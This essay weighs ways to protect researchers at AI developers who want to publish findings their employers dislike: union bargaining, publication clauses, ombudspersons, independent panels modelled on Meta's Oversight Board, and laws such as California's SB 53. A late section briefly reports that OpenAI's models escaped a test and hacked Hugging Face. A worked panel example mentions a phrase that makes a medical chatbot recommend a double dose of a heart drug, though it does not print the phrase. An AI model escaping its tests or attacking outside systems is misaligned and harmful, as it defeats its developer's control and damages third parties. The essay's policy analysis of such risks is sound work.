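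Winning the ballot might not help much with any of this. A Google DeepMind spokesperson described the unions' request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), and Steinhorn reports that management now argues that staff may negotiate over little else. This argument has a solid basis in British law, because when the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to include other matters. British law also presumes that a collective agreement is not itself a binding contract unless the parties write that it is, though its terms can still bind the employer once they become part of each person's employment contract.

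So the union would have to persuade Google to discuss publication. There is a precedent in Canada, where government scientists have a right to speak in their collective agreement. DeepMind's staff have some leverage. Union supporters told Steinhorn that the company worries about losing people who are hard to replace and has made no layoffs in years, and the campaign has discussed strikes in which researchers would stop work on products such as Google's Gemini models. Other current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry have weakened workers since 2018, when protests forced Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. The union's supporters have an interest in sounding strong, but Google's retreat on the lifetime clause suggests that they have at least some influence. A new law also helps recruitment by giving unions a right to enter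 workplaces, and Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

### Could a researcher use the right?

Critics doubt that one employee can enforce anything against a company worth trillions of dollars. Norvel could get a temporary court order against publication within days, and opposing it might cost the researcher her savings. The contract can reduce this imbalance by making Norvel pay her legal costs, and a union could bring the case for her, but Norvel would still have the advantage. Medical trial contracts have long included publication rights, so medicine offers better evidence than AI has so far of whether companies honour such rights.

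Another worry is that secrets will leak. The closed list of deletions protects the secrets that Norvel spots, but silence counts as consent, so if a reviewer falls ill and misses the deadline, instructions for serious harm could be published. Norvel's mistake would then endanger other people. The clause would be safer if a missed deadline never allowed such instructions to be published, and if she had to send a final reminder a week before submitting, which would add little to her work.

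Norvel could also withhold the patient conversations from any researcher who has the clause. The clause can't prevent this unless the contract also guarantees access to data, which a company would find much harder to accept.

Very few researchers would probably sue, because suing an employer is slow and a researcher may fear that no other developer will hire her afterwards. But people obey contracts that nobody has tested in court. DeepMind's staff held back because of a clause that they suspected was unenforceable. A clause in the researcher's favour might influence managers in the same way, since a company lawyer will probably advise them to allow publication. The effect on managers is likely to be weaker, because a researcher who misjudges her contract could lose her house, whereas Norvel might not notice the amount it would lose.

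The right is most useful when the company's objection is obviously commercial, as with the demand to delete the main finding. Disputes over whether a passage is really a trade secret or dangerous are harder. The clause sends those to an arbitrator, so its value depends heavily on who the arbitrator is and how quickly they can rule.

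## The case for an independent person or panel to settle disputes

Norvel is a poor judge of the paper on patients who write poor English, because it may lose money if the paper is published. The author is also a poor judge, because she has spent months on the study and may not know which details a competitor would pay for. Supporters of independent adjudication conclude that somebody with no stake in the paper should settle such disputes.

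Norvel would also benefit. When a company cuts a paragraph on its own, outsiders may suspect it is hiding something damaging, and the company can't answer them without revealing the paragraph. A ruling from independent people who have read it is more convincing. Past rulings would also help both sides predict how the next dispute will end, so many disputes would probably settle early.

### Advising, mediating and deciding

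Besides an ombudsperson and an adjudicator, Norvel could appoint a mediator, who talks to both sides and looks for wording each can accept. One person should not do all three jobs. A researcher would hesitate to confide in someone who might later rule against her, and Norvel could not answer accusations she had made in private.

Norvel could set up the three posts like this.

| | Ombudsperson | Mediator | Adjudicator |
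|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Management and researchers choose together, for a single four-year term | The two sides choose someone for each dispute | Each side picks one member from an agreed list, and those two pick a third |
| Funding | Norvel pays four years' budget in advance | Norvel pays a flat fee, whatever the outcome | A trust pays, from money that Norvel cannot take back |
| Protection from dismissal | Removal only for misconduct, and only if the researchers agree | Either side may end the mediation, but Norvel still pays the fee | No removal during a case, and never because of a ruling |
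| Access to documents | Whatever the researcher brings, plus a right to ask Norvel for more | What each side chooses to show | The draft, the review file and related messages; if Norvel withholds one, the panel may assume that it would have helped the author |
| Deadline | A first reply within five days | One week, while the adjudicators are already reading | 14 days |
| Power to publish | A yearly report on complaints, without names | None | The ruling and its reasons, minus any secrets |

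The ombudsperson's term is not renewable because someone who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please management.

The ombudsperson is the only one of the three who can do much about a refused topic or a sudden reassignment, because neither involves a disputed passage that a panel could rule on. If three researchers complain in one year that the same vice-president denied them data, the ombudsperson can report the pattern without naming them, although the vice-president may guess who they are.

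*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests a similar role for a company's ethics board, which it defines as a group meant to promote the organisation's ethical behaviour. The board could be a contact point for whistleblowers. It could take a researcher's concern to the company's directors, or advise her to find a lawyer or even to leak the information to the press or a government agency. Because the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it, showing it confidential material would be less risky for her than showing an outsider. But she would have to know about the board and trust it, and the paper warns that this role could easily make things worse.

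### What research ombudspersons can do

In 1999 the DFG, Germany's main public research funder, created a national research ombudsperson for anyone connected with German research. The office is now a committee of at least four experienced researchers, according to the DFG's *Ombuds Committee for Research Integrity* (2024). ENRIO's *German Research Ombudsman (Ombudsman für die Wissenschaft)* describes the members as honorary, with four-year terms renewable once. Universities also appoint their own ombudspersons, and a researcher may go to either.

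The committee advises and mediates in confidence. *Länderinformation Deutschland* (2025), a guide from Austria's research integrity agency, OeAWI, explains that the committee does not hold formal investigations, punish anyone or overrule a local ombudsperson. In Germany, the person who hears a complaint is already separate from the people who judge it. A local ombudsperson who suspects misconduct passes the case to a university commission, which investigates and recommends a penalty. The university's leaders usually impose it.

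The DFG's code of good practice also has a rule that would help at Norvel. A co-author may refuse consent to publication only by making a verifiable criticism of the data, methods or results. But the code governs scientists and has no force over a vice-president at a private company.

Much of this work is advice. The University of Göttingen's *OGWP Bericht 2025* describes an office that advises researchers on questions and conflicts about good practice and takes reports of suspected misconduct. The office also writes a yearly report for the university's senate and meets regularly with the president. Formal cases can be rare even when many people ask for help. Austria's national commission took on nine new cases in 2023, down from 21 in 2022, though inquiries to its office stayed high, according to OeAWI's *Annual Report 2023* (2025). Most people who approach such an office may need only advice,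 not a ruling.

Critics could say that these offices hear complaints and change little. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in publicly funded health research, received 446 allegations in 2025 and closed 177 matters. It published two findings of misconduct (The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*). Low counts have several explanations, and a former director said of an earlier year with few findings that some investigations find no misconduct. By contrast, Austria's science fund, which can withdraw grants, found violations in 47 of the 116 suspected cases it handled between 2008 and 2025. Its penalties ranged from warning letters to repayment of the money (FWF's *Statistics on suspected violations of the guidelines for good scientific practice*).

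All these bodies mainly judge whether researchers have behaved badly, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often an ombudsperson would get a paper published when an employer wanted to suppress it. US government agencies have integrity officers whose work is closer to handling such disputes. An ombudsperson at Norvel would at least need the right to refer a dispute to someone who can decide it.

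She would also need more protection than her German counterparts, because Norvel would be a party to every dispute. The DFG funds the German national committee, and the DFG's secretary general chairs it, but the DFG is seldom a party to the disputes. Protecting her from dismissal won't help much if Norvel can abolish her post. The United States lost ombuds offices in 2025, according to Ombuds Blog's *2025 year in review* (2025).

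### One paper before a panel

Suppose the author and Norvel fail to agree, and on 14 April she takes the dispute to a panel made up of a trade-secrets lawyer, a statistician and a doctor. The panel has until 28 April to decide, two days before the 60-day review period in her contract ends. Suppose also that the contract lets the panel correct scientific errors as well as remove secrets and dangerous instructions.

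The study compares 1,000 chatbot conversations with patients who write fluent English and 1,000 with patients who write poor English. Doctors judged the chatbot's advice dangerous in 20 of the fluent conversations and 40 of the others. Norvel says the paper reveals trade secrets and its scholarship is weak. The author says Norvel is suppressing it to protect a contract with a hospital chain. She has an email in which the head of sales asks the reviewers to "find something wrong with this" before the contract comes up for renewal.

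| Passage | Norvel's objection | Author's reply | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| An appendix quotes the chatbot's hidden instructions. | They are a trade secret. | Readers need them to understand the fault. | Delete. Competitors could copy them, and a one-sentence description is enough for readers. |
| "Dangerous advice was twice as common." | The sample is too small, and rivals' salespeople would use the figure. | The count is correct. | Keep, but add the margin of error. The risk that rivals will quote a test result doesn't make it a secret. |
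| "Poor English causes the chatbot to give dangerous advice." | The study does not establish a cause. | No other cause is plausible. | Reword. The two groups may have asked about different illnesses. |
| "Norvel should withdraw the chatbot." | This is opinion. | Readers can see that. | Keep. |
| The paper gives a phrase that makes the chatbot recommend a double dose of a heart drug. | Somebody could use it to hurt a patient. | Doctors need to recognise the fault. | Withhold until 30 May while Norvel repairs it, by two votes to one. |

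The statistician can check the complaint about sample size. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/40 + 1/20 − 2/1,000), or about 0.27, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 1.2 to 3.4. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the true ratio could be well below or well above two. Readers should see this range, and Norvel has no good reason to delete the finding.

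The panel can also ask how Norvel treated papers it liked. If its reviewers had approved a study of patient satisfaction based on 300 conversations, their sudden concern about sample size would look like a pretext. This comparison is probably the best test of a complaint about weak scholarship, because a hostile reviewer could find weaknesses in almost any paper.

The panel would remove the hidden instructions whatever the head of sales had written in the email, because a company with a bad motive can still own a real secret. The email would matter much more if Norvel later moved the author to another project and she claimed retaliation.

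The ruling on the heart drug is the hardest. The panel can find out whether the phrase works, whether anyone has already published it and how long a repair will take. It then has to weigh the chance that someone will misuse the phrase against the chance that a doctor who has read the paper will catch a dangerous dose. The member who voted to publish at once may have agreed with the others on every fact. An independent panel has no special insight into how much risk is acceptable, but unlike Norvel and the author, its members gain nothing from either answer.

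### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example of an adjudicator that a technology company pays for and has agreed to obey. It decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and took its first cases in 2020. It does not rule on research, but Norvel could copy much of its structure.

The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) strongly protect its members. Meta funds a trust with money it cannot take back, and chooses the trustees. The trustees appoint members whom the board has approved, and can remove them only for breaking the board's code of conduct, not for their decisions about posts. Meta must carry out the board's decisions within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It may check a decision for private information but may not change the substance.

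Some of the other rules would work badly in a publication dispute. Meta may refuse a request for further information if it decides that the board does not reasonably need the information, or if legal privilege covers it. At Norvel, a similar rule could keep the email from the head of sales out of the case. The board also can't review Meta's decisions on intellectual property complaints. A similar exclusion at Norvel could prevent review of trade secret claims, probably the most common ground for dispute.

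Outsiders often struggle to get documents even when the law is on their side. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between social media companies and their users under European Union law, though its decisions don't bind the companies. By the end of August 2025 it had made over 1,500 decisions, more than three-quarters of them against the company (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2025). But in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the companies were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needed for an independent review (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026). Norvel's panel should therefore be able to count a missing document against the company.

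The Oversight Board is also slow. It may take 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. An expedited case takes at most 30 days, but Meta must request or agree to that procedure. Some decisions have taken most of a year, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. Norvel could replace the chatbot in that time. A panel can probably work faster on one paper than on a question about free speech across several countries, and Appeals Centre Europe cut its average handling time to a few weeks. But 14 days is ambitious, and Norvel would need to have its list of adjudicators ready before any dispute began.

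*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta has kept its promise to honour the board's decisions on individual posts and has implemented 75% of its more than 300 non-binding recommendations. The board has an interest in looking effective, although its own data team checks what Meta has done.

The board has been much less willing to criticise Meta in general. In 2025, current and former employees testified that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality, and a judge said that Meta's lawyers had told staff to block or delete research on teenagers' mental health. Meta disputes much of the criticism it faced that year. Platformer noted that December that the board had not responded publicly. Research was outside the board's remit, but its co-chair Paolo Carozza agreed that it had room to speak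 more generally. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation, blamed the way Meta funds it, saying that many members receive "a very nice paycheck" and would rather keep it.

### Who pays, and who loses if the panel stops working

The board's recent finances suggest that Klonick was right to worry. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In spring 2026, sources said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop paying (Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*). Meta was also sending it fewer cases. Reuters reported that on 28 May the board announced another $13 million to keep it running through 2028. That money adds to what the trust already holds, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 commitment, but the board is probably a smaller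 operation now.

A trust protects only the money already in it, so Norvel could obey every ruling and still let the fund run out. If several developers shared a panel, no single company could close it by leaving. Schuett and colleagues add that an ethics board serving more than one company could gain expertise and spread its costs. But companies may not volunteer to join, since no social media company besides Meta joined the Oversight Board in its first five years.

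A better protection is a contract term that sets out what happens if there is no ruling. Under the clause in the Norvel researcher's contract, she may publish a disputed passage unless an arbitrator rules against her in time. Norvel therefore needs a ruling to block publication, and would hurt itself by withholding money or documents from the panel. If the contract kept every disputed passage secret until a ruling, Norvel would benefit from each delay. The exception for instructions that would help someone cause serious harm should apply here too.

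To prevent leaks, adjudicators could read the paper on Norvel's own computers, sign confidentiality agreements and promise not to work for a competitor for two years. The Oversight Board already requires its members to use devices that meet Meta's security standards. Finding independent adjudicators may be harder than preventing leaks, since many people who understand the most advanced AI systems have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one.

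### What AI developers have tried

AI companies have experimented with ethics boards, but Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 that only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions. In late 2025 the Oversight Board still described itself as the only body of its kind. Neither account includes an AI developer that lets an independent office overrule it on a researcher's paper, though a company could have such an arrangement privately.

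Advisory boards have a poor record. Google announced an external council on advanced technology in 2019 and closed it a week later after protests over some of its members. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Their resignations drew attention to the plan, but if a publication panel resigned, authors would have nobody to hear their cases. The contract should let authors publish if Norvel fails to replace the panel.

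DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But a company's senior managers can disband an internal committee whenever they like. Schuett and colleagues think an external board can bind a company through a contract, although the worst legal consequence of breaking the contract would be liability for breach. They also expect many companies to refuse to create such a powerful board.

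The ethics board they suggest might not favour publication either. It would oversee the release of models and research to reduce risks, including the misuse of findings, so it could become another body that blocks publication. The panel at Norvel has a narrower job, because it can remove only what the contract allows and must explain each removal.

Interest in outside oversight of AI developers is growing. Carozza has promised to share the Oversight Board's lessons with them (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Another board member, Suzanne Nossel, has called for oversight of the document that Anthropic uses to guide its model Claude (Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*). The Living Library summarises a proposal for courts inside AI companies that would interpret ambiguous rules for their models. Both proposals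 concern the behaviour of AI models, and neither would give researchers somewhere to appeal when a company blocks a paper.

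## The case for legal mandates

Supporters of legal mandates argue that only law can protect research through a change of management or a weaker job market, because Norvel could not repeal a statute. It could withdraw an internal policy, leave the publication clause out of the next researcher's contract, or let a panel's funding run out. A statute would also cover junior researchers who had no bargaining power when they joined.

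Law could also solve a problem that a well-meaning company can't solve alone. If Norvel publishes a study showing that its chatbot endangers some patients, its rivals' salespeople will quote the study to clinics, even though nobody has checked whether their own chatbots are worse. Norvel has much less to lose if the law requires its rivals to publish similar tests.

American law did little to protect the AI employees who tried to speak out in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks that worried Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter were not yet illegal.

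### Four legal tools

A legislature has four main tools, and each would do something different for the paper on patients who write poor English.

- Protection for people who report dangers would forbid Norvel to punish the author for telling certain officials about certain risks.
- A limit on gagging contracts would make some secrecy and non-disparagement terms unenforceable, though Norvel would still own her text.
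- A duty to disclose findings would make Norvel publish results itself, as American law requires for many clinical trials. Norvel would write the summary.
- A compulsory audit with publication rights would send in an outsider to test the chatbot and publish the results. The fault might then become public even if Norvel had cancelled her study.

Whistleblower law protects researchers who report to a named recipient, such as a state's attorney general. It may not protect them if they send the same pages to a journal, though people easily mistake it for a right to publish.

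### What California's SB 53 protects

The most detailed American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. In late January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), could name only OpenAI and xAI as qualifying companies, though the number has probably grown.

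Norvel would fall outside the Act if it built its chatbot on another company's model, as a small health firm probably would. This example assumes instead that Norvel has trained its own frontier model.

California law gives employees of AI developers two levels of protection. Under the state's general whistleblower law, any employee may report a violation of the law, including SB 53, to the government or to someone at the company who can correct it. SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may also report some dangers even when no law has been broken. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. LawAI thinks the definition could cover a large share of a developer's staff or only a few specialists,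 and courts may have to decide. Neither law protects contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
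- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from taking her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. An agreement like OpenAI's could still forbid staff to criticise the company in a newspaper, as long as it exempted reports to these recipients. The definition of a covered employee also doesn't mention former employees, who are the people an exit agreement binds.

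Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share reports and responses every quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights. LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who sent a report, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and that the Act doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

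The remedies are the strongest part of SB 53. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. The Act makes retaliation easier to prove for covered employees. Once an employee shows that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct will deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the judge may make the developer pay her legal fees.

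The state's own penalty for retaliation is weak. LawAI points out that California can fine an employer at most $10,000 for it, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the Act's other rules. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue.

### A nerve agent and a waiting room

Two Norvel researchers might both be responsible for assessing critical safety incidents. One finds that the model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and learns that managers plan to release the model anyway. The other has written the paper on patients who write poor English.

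| | Nerve-agent result | Poor-English result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it show a catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe that it could cause harm on the required scale | Probably not |
| Whom can she safely tell? | The attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague who can investigate | The same people, but only if she reasonably believes that Norvel has broken a law |
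| Does she gain a right to publish? | No | No |

The finding about patients with poor English fails SB 53's test even if the harm is large. The study found 20 additional dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations with these patients. If 100,000 of them each used the chatbot once, they would receive 2,000 additional dangerous answers, and if one in 20 of those led to a serious injury, 100 people would be hurt. That is well above the threshold of 50, but the injuries would happen separately, and SB 53 covers only harm from a single incident. Bad medical advice also isn't one of the three dangers the law lists. California's general law might still protect the author's report, but she would need to reasonably believe both that the disparity exists and that it breaks a discrimination or consumer law.

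A labour-market study would probably get even less protection. If an economist at Norvel found that clinics using the chatbot had cut their reception staff by a third, the finding would involve no physical danger and no obvious breach of the law. A California law signed in September 2026 requires employers to disclose whether AI caused a mass layoff, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), but that duty would apply to a clinic that dismissed its staff and would not require Norvel to release the economist's paper.

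The nerve-agent researcher can't publish either. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Her report is exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may share it with lawmakers or other agencies, but has no clear mandate to intervene if Norvel has broken no law. Secrecy makes some sense for a nerve agent, but much less for the poor-English paper, which doctors and patients could use immediately.

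### How California chose its threshold

Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics what should replace it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and public information as ways to learn what developers know. It also proposed legal protection ("safe harbours") for outside evaluators, and advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit a policy's purpose and revise them as the technology changes. It did not cover AI's effects on jobs.

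The California working group's draft report proposed a fairly generous test for whistleblowers. It would protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure concerns a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as quoted in LawAI's comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Federal law already uses this test for government employees. SB 53 adopted almost the same phrase but added "resulting from a catastrophic risk". Without that addition, disclosing the poor-English result could well qualify for protection.

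The addition keeps officials from sorting through every complaint about a chatbot, but it also leaves out a problem that scholars originally proposed whistleblower protection to address. Katyal recommended such protection in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* as a way to expose biased algorithms that companies keep secret.

### Other laws and bills

New York's general whistleblower law already gives more protection to the poor-English study than SB 53 does. According to LawAI, the law covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of significant harm to even one person. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts most of its new duties on developers.

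Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires developers to report risks from their models (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the Illinois law as based on California's and New York's, and all three as aimed at catastrophic risks. The new duties in each state would therefore probably not cover the paper on patients.

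The European Union links its AI Act to the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report violations they learn about through work. The directive covers contractors, and LawAI notes that it extends to family members. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, generally if an earlier report brought no adequate response or if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. This comes closer to a right to speak publicly than anything in SB 53, but it doesn't protect a researcher whose paper reveals a harmful but lawful practice. Google DeepMind's London staff can't rely on the directive, because Britain has left the EU.

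The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who tell federal authorities, Congress or their managers about serious AI dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen current proposals. By mid-September, Congress had almost lost its chance to pass any AI law before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). The bill appears not to have passed since, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

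| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main use to a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Protects reports about catastrophic risks and violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Set standards for outside auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted in late 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents |
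| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026 | Makes developers report risks |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Linked since August 2026 | Protect reports of violations, sometimes to the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Would protect reports of serious dangers to federal authorities |

A legislature could go much further by requiring every large developer to put something like the 60-day publication clause in its research contracts, and forbidding anyone to waive the clause. None of these laws and bills appears to do so.

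### Making companies and auditors publish

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

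The company still writes the summary, and a researcher can't make it include her numbers. She has some leverage, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and any employee may report a violation. If her tests found that the model could help make a nerve agent and Norvel announced that they had found nothing, she could tell the attorney general. But Norvel could leave the poor-English result out of the summary, because the duty covers only catastrophic risks.

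An outside auditor could write a more independent account. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing and California's could conflict with them.

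These laws mainly regulate auditors, and a developer may not have to hire one. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release, but the legislature would have to enact that. Auditors would also need more power than the September laws seem to give them. Under those laws, a covered audit examines whether a company has the controls and processes that state law requires. An auditor could therefore approve Norvel's paperwork without testing how the chatbot treats patients who write poor English. To replace the suppressed study, the auditor would need to choose her own questions, see the patient conversations and publish what she found. Publication matters most to the public, and neither law is known to guarantee it.

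### Enforcement so far

Nobody appears to have won a case or paid a penalty under SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted weak enforcement because the Act holds developers to their own safety commitments but has no systematic way to check that they comply. Enforcement relies instead on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

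The lack of cases is hard to interpret after less than a year. Companies may be complying, or employees may not trust the law enough to use it. The attorney general may also have received reports that remain confidential. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of covered employees' reports, which should show whether anyone is using the new protection. The New York and Illinois laws are too recent to provide much evidence.

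### Secrets in more hands

Every mandatory disclosure gives more people access to a company's secrets. Developers already worry about leaks through outside reviewers, and a government office that stores their risk reports would attract hackers. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the technology association Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents.

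SB 53 reduces the danger by allowing redactions, restricting access to reports on internal use, and requiring officials to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on. These precautions also keep information from the public. A law that required developers to publish only the error rates of a chatbot already in use would need few of these precautions.

Companies may also argue that compulsory publication violates their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to report measured error rates would probably be easier to defend, because it would cover facts about a product rather than the company's opinions.

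### Would a duty to publish discourage research?

A company that must publish all its findings may choose not to investigate. Suppose Norvel is deciding whether to fund the poor-English study, which would cost $200,000 and has an even chance of finding a serious fault. Finding the fault early would save Norvel $1 million in lawsuits. If Norvel had to publish, a bad result would cost it $3 million in lost sales and a good result would bring in $500,000.

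| | Norvel may keep the result private | Norvel must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Serious fault (50%) | $1 million gained | $2 million lost |
| No serious fault (50%) | $0 | $500,000 gained |
| Cost of the study | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected result | $300,000 gained | $950,000 lost |

If Norvel had a duty to publish the result, it would cancel a study it would otherwise have run. The duty would hurt patients, because Norvel would never find the fault and so never fix it. This is probably the best argument against disclosure mandates, but it rests on incentives, and evidence of how AI companies respond to such a duty is still lacking.

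Whether the study is worth running depends heavily on lost sales. It would still be worthwhile if a bad result cost Norvel less than $1.1 million in sales. A law requiring every competitor to publish would reduce the loss, because clinics would compare several flawed chatbots instead of reading only about Norvel's.

Lawmakers could also require the study itself, so that Norvel gained nothing by staying ignorant. Norvel might then choose an easy test, with 100 conversations when it needed 2,000, so somebody else would have to set the method. This could work for a known problem such as unequal error rates, but not for questions that no legislator has thought of, which internal researchers are especially useful for finding. A sensible mandate might therefore require publication of a few standard tests and leave exploratory research alone. Protecting people who report dangers gives the company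 less reason to avoid research, because it doesn't force the company to publish anything.

Even under a cautious law like SB 53, large developers still have an incentive to promise little. The law holds each of them to its own safety framework, so a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer to break.

### Laws fitted to yesterday's risks

SB 53 was less than a year old when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Act did not cover this serious incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the Act, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).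 The governor's November recommendations would expand incident reporting.

The Act requires a yearly review, but only of the definitions that decide which models and companies it covers. The list of catastrophic risks stays the same unless the legislature changes it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, warns that making rules too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours compulsory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

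Whistleblower law can avoid some of this trouble by protecting anyone who reasonably believes the public is in serious danger. Legislators then don't have to predict whether the danger will come from a weapon, a hack or a medical chatbot. Employers would find such a law less predictable, but researchers could use it for a risk that nobody had identified when it passed.

Legislatures can also take protection away. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to block state regulation of AI (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, 2026). A Senate draft would go further and override state AI laws, though it would also impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. To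 escape a statute, a company has to persuade lawmakers in public, which is much harder than changing its own policy, but the largest AI developers can afford to try.

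## The case for doing critical research outside the company

The researcher who wrote the poor-English study would still work for Norvel under an internal rule, a publication clause, an arbitration panel or a whistleblower law. Some critics of the industry think this is the real problem. Whoever pays a researcher also decides whether to hire her, what work to reward and when to close her team, and these critics doubt that any contract could cover all of that. They want universities, nonprofits and governments to fund and do the critical research.

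Timnit Gebru acted on this view in December 2021, a year after she left Google, when she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. One of its first projects used satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African townships, a question that no AI company had much reason to pay for. In a Guardian article that month, *For truly ethical AI, its research must be independent from big tech*, Gebru argued that the military and then the technology companies had set the direction of AI research, and that public money should support institutes independent of the companies. She also admitted that leaving Google had not made her fully independent, because technology leaders influence philanthropy too, and if she offended a funder, her colleagues could lose their jobs along with her.

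### How company money reaches universities

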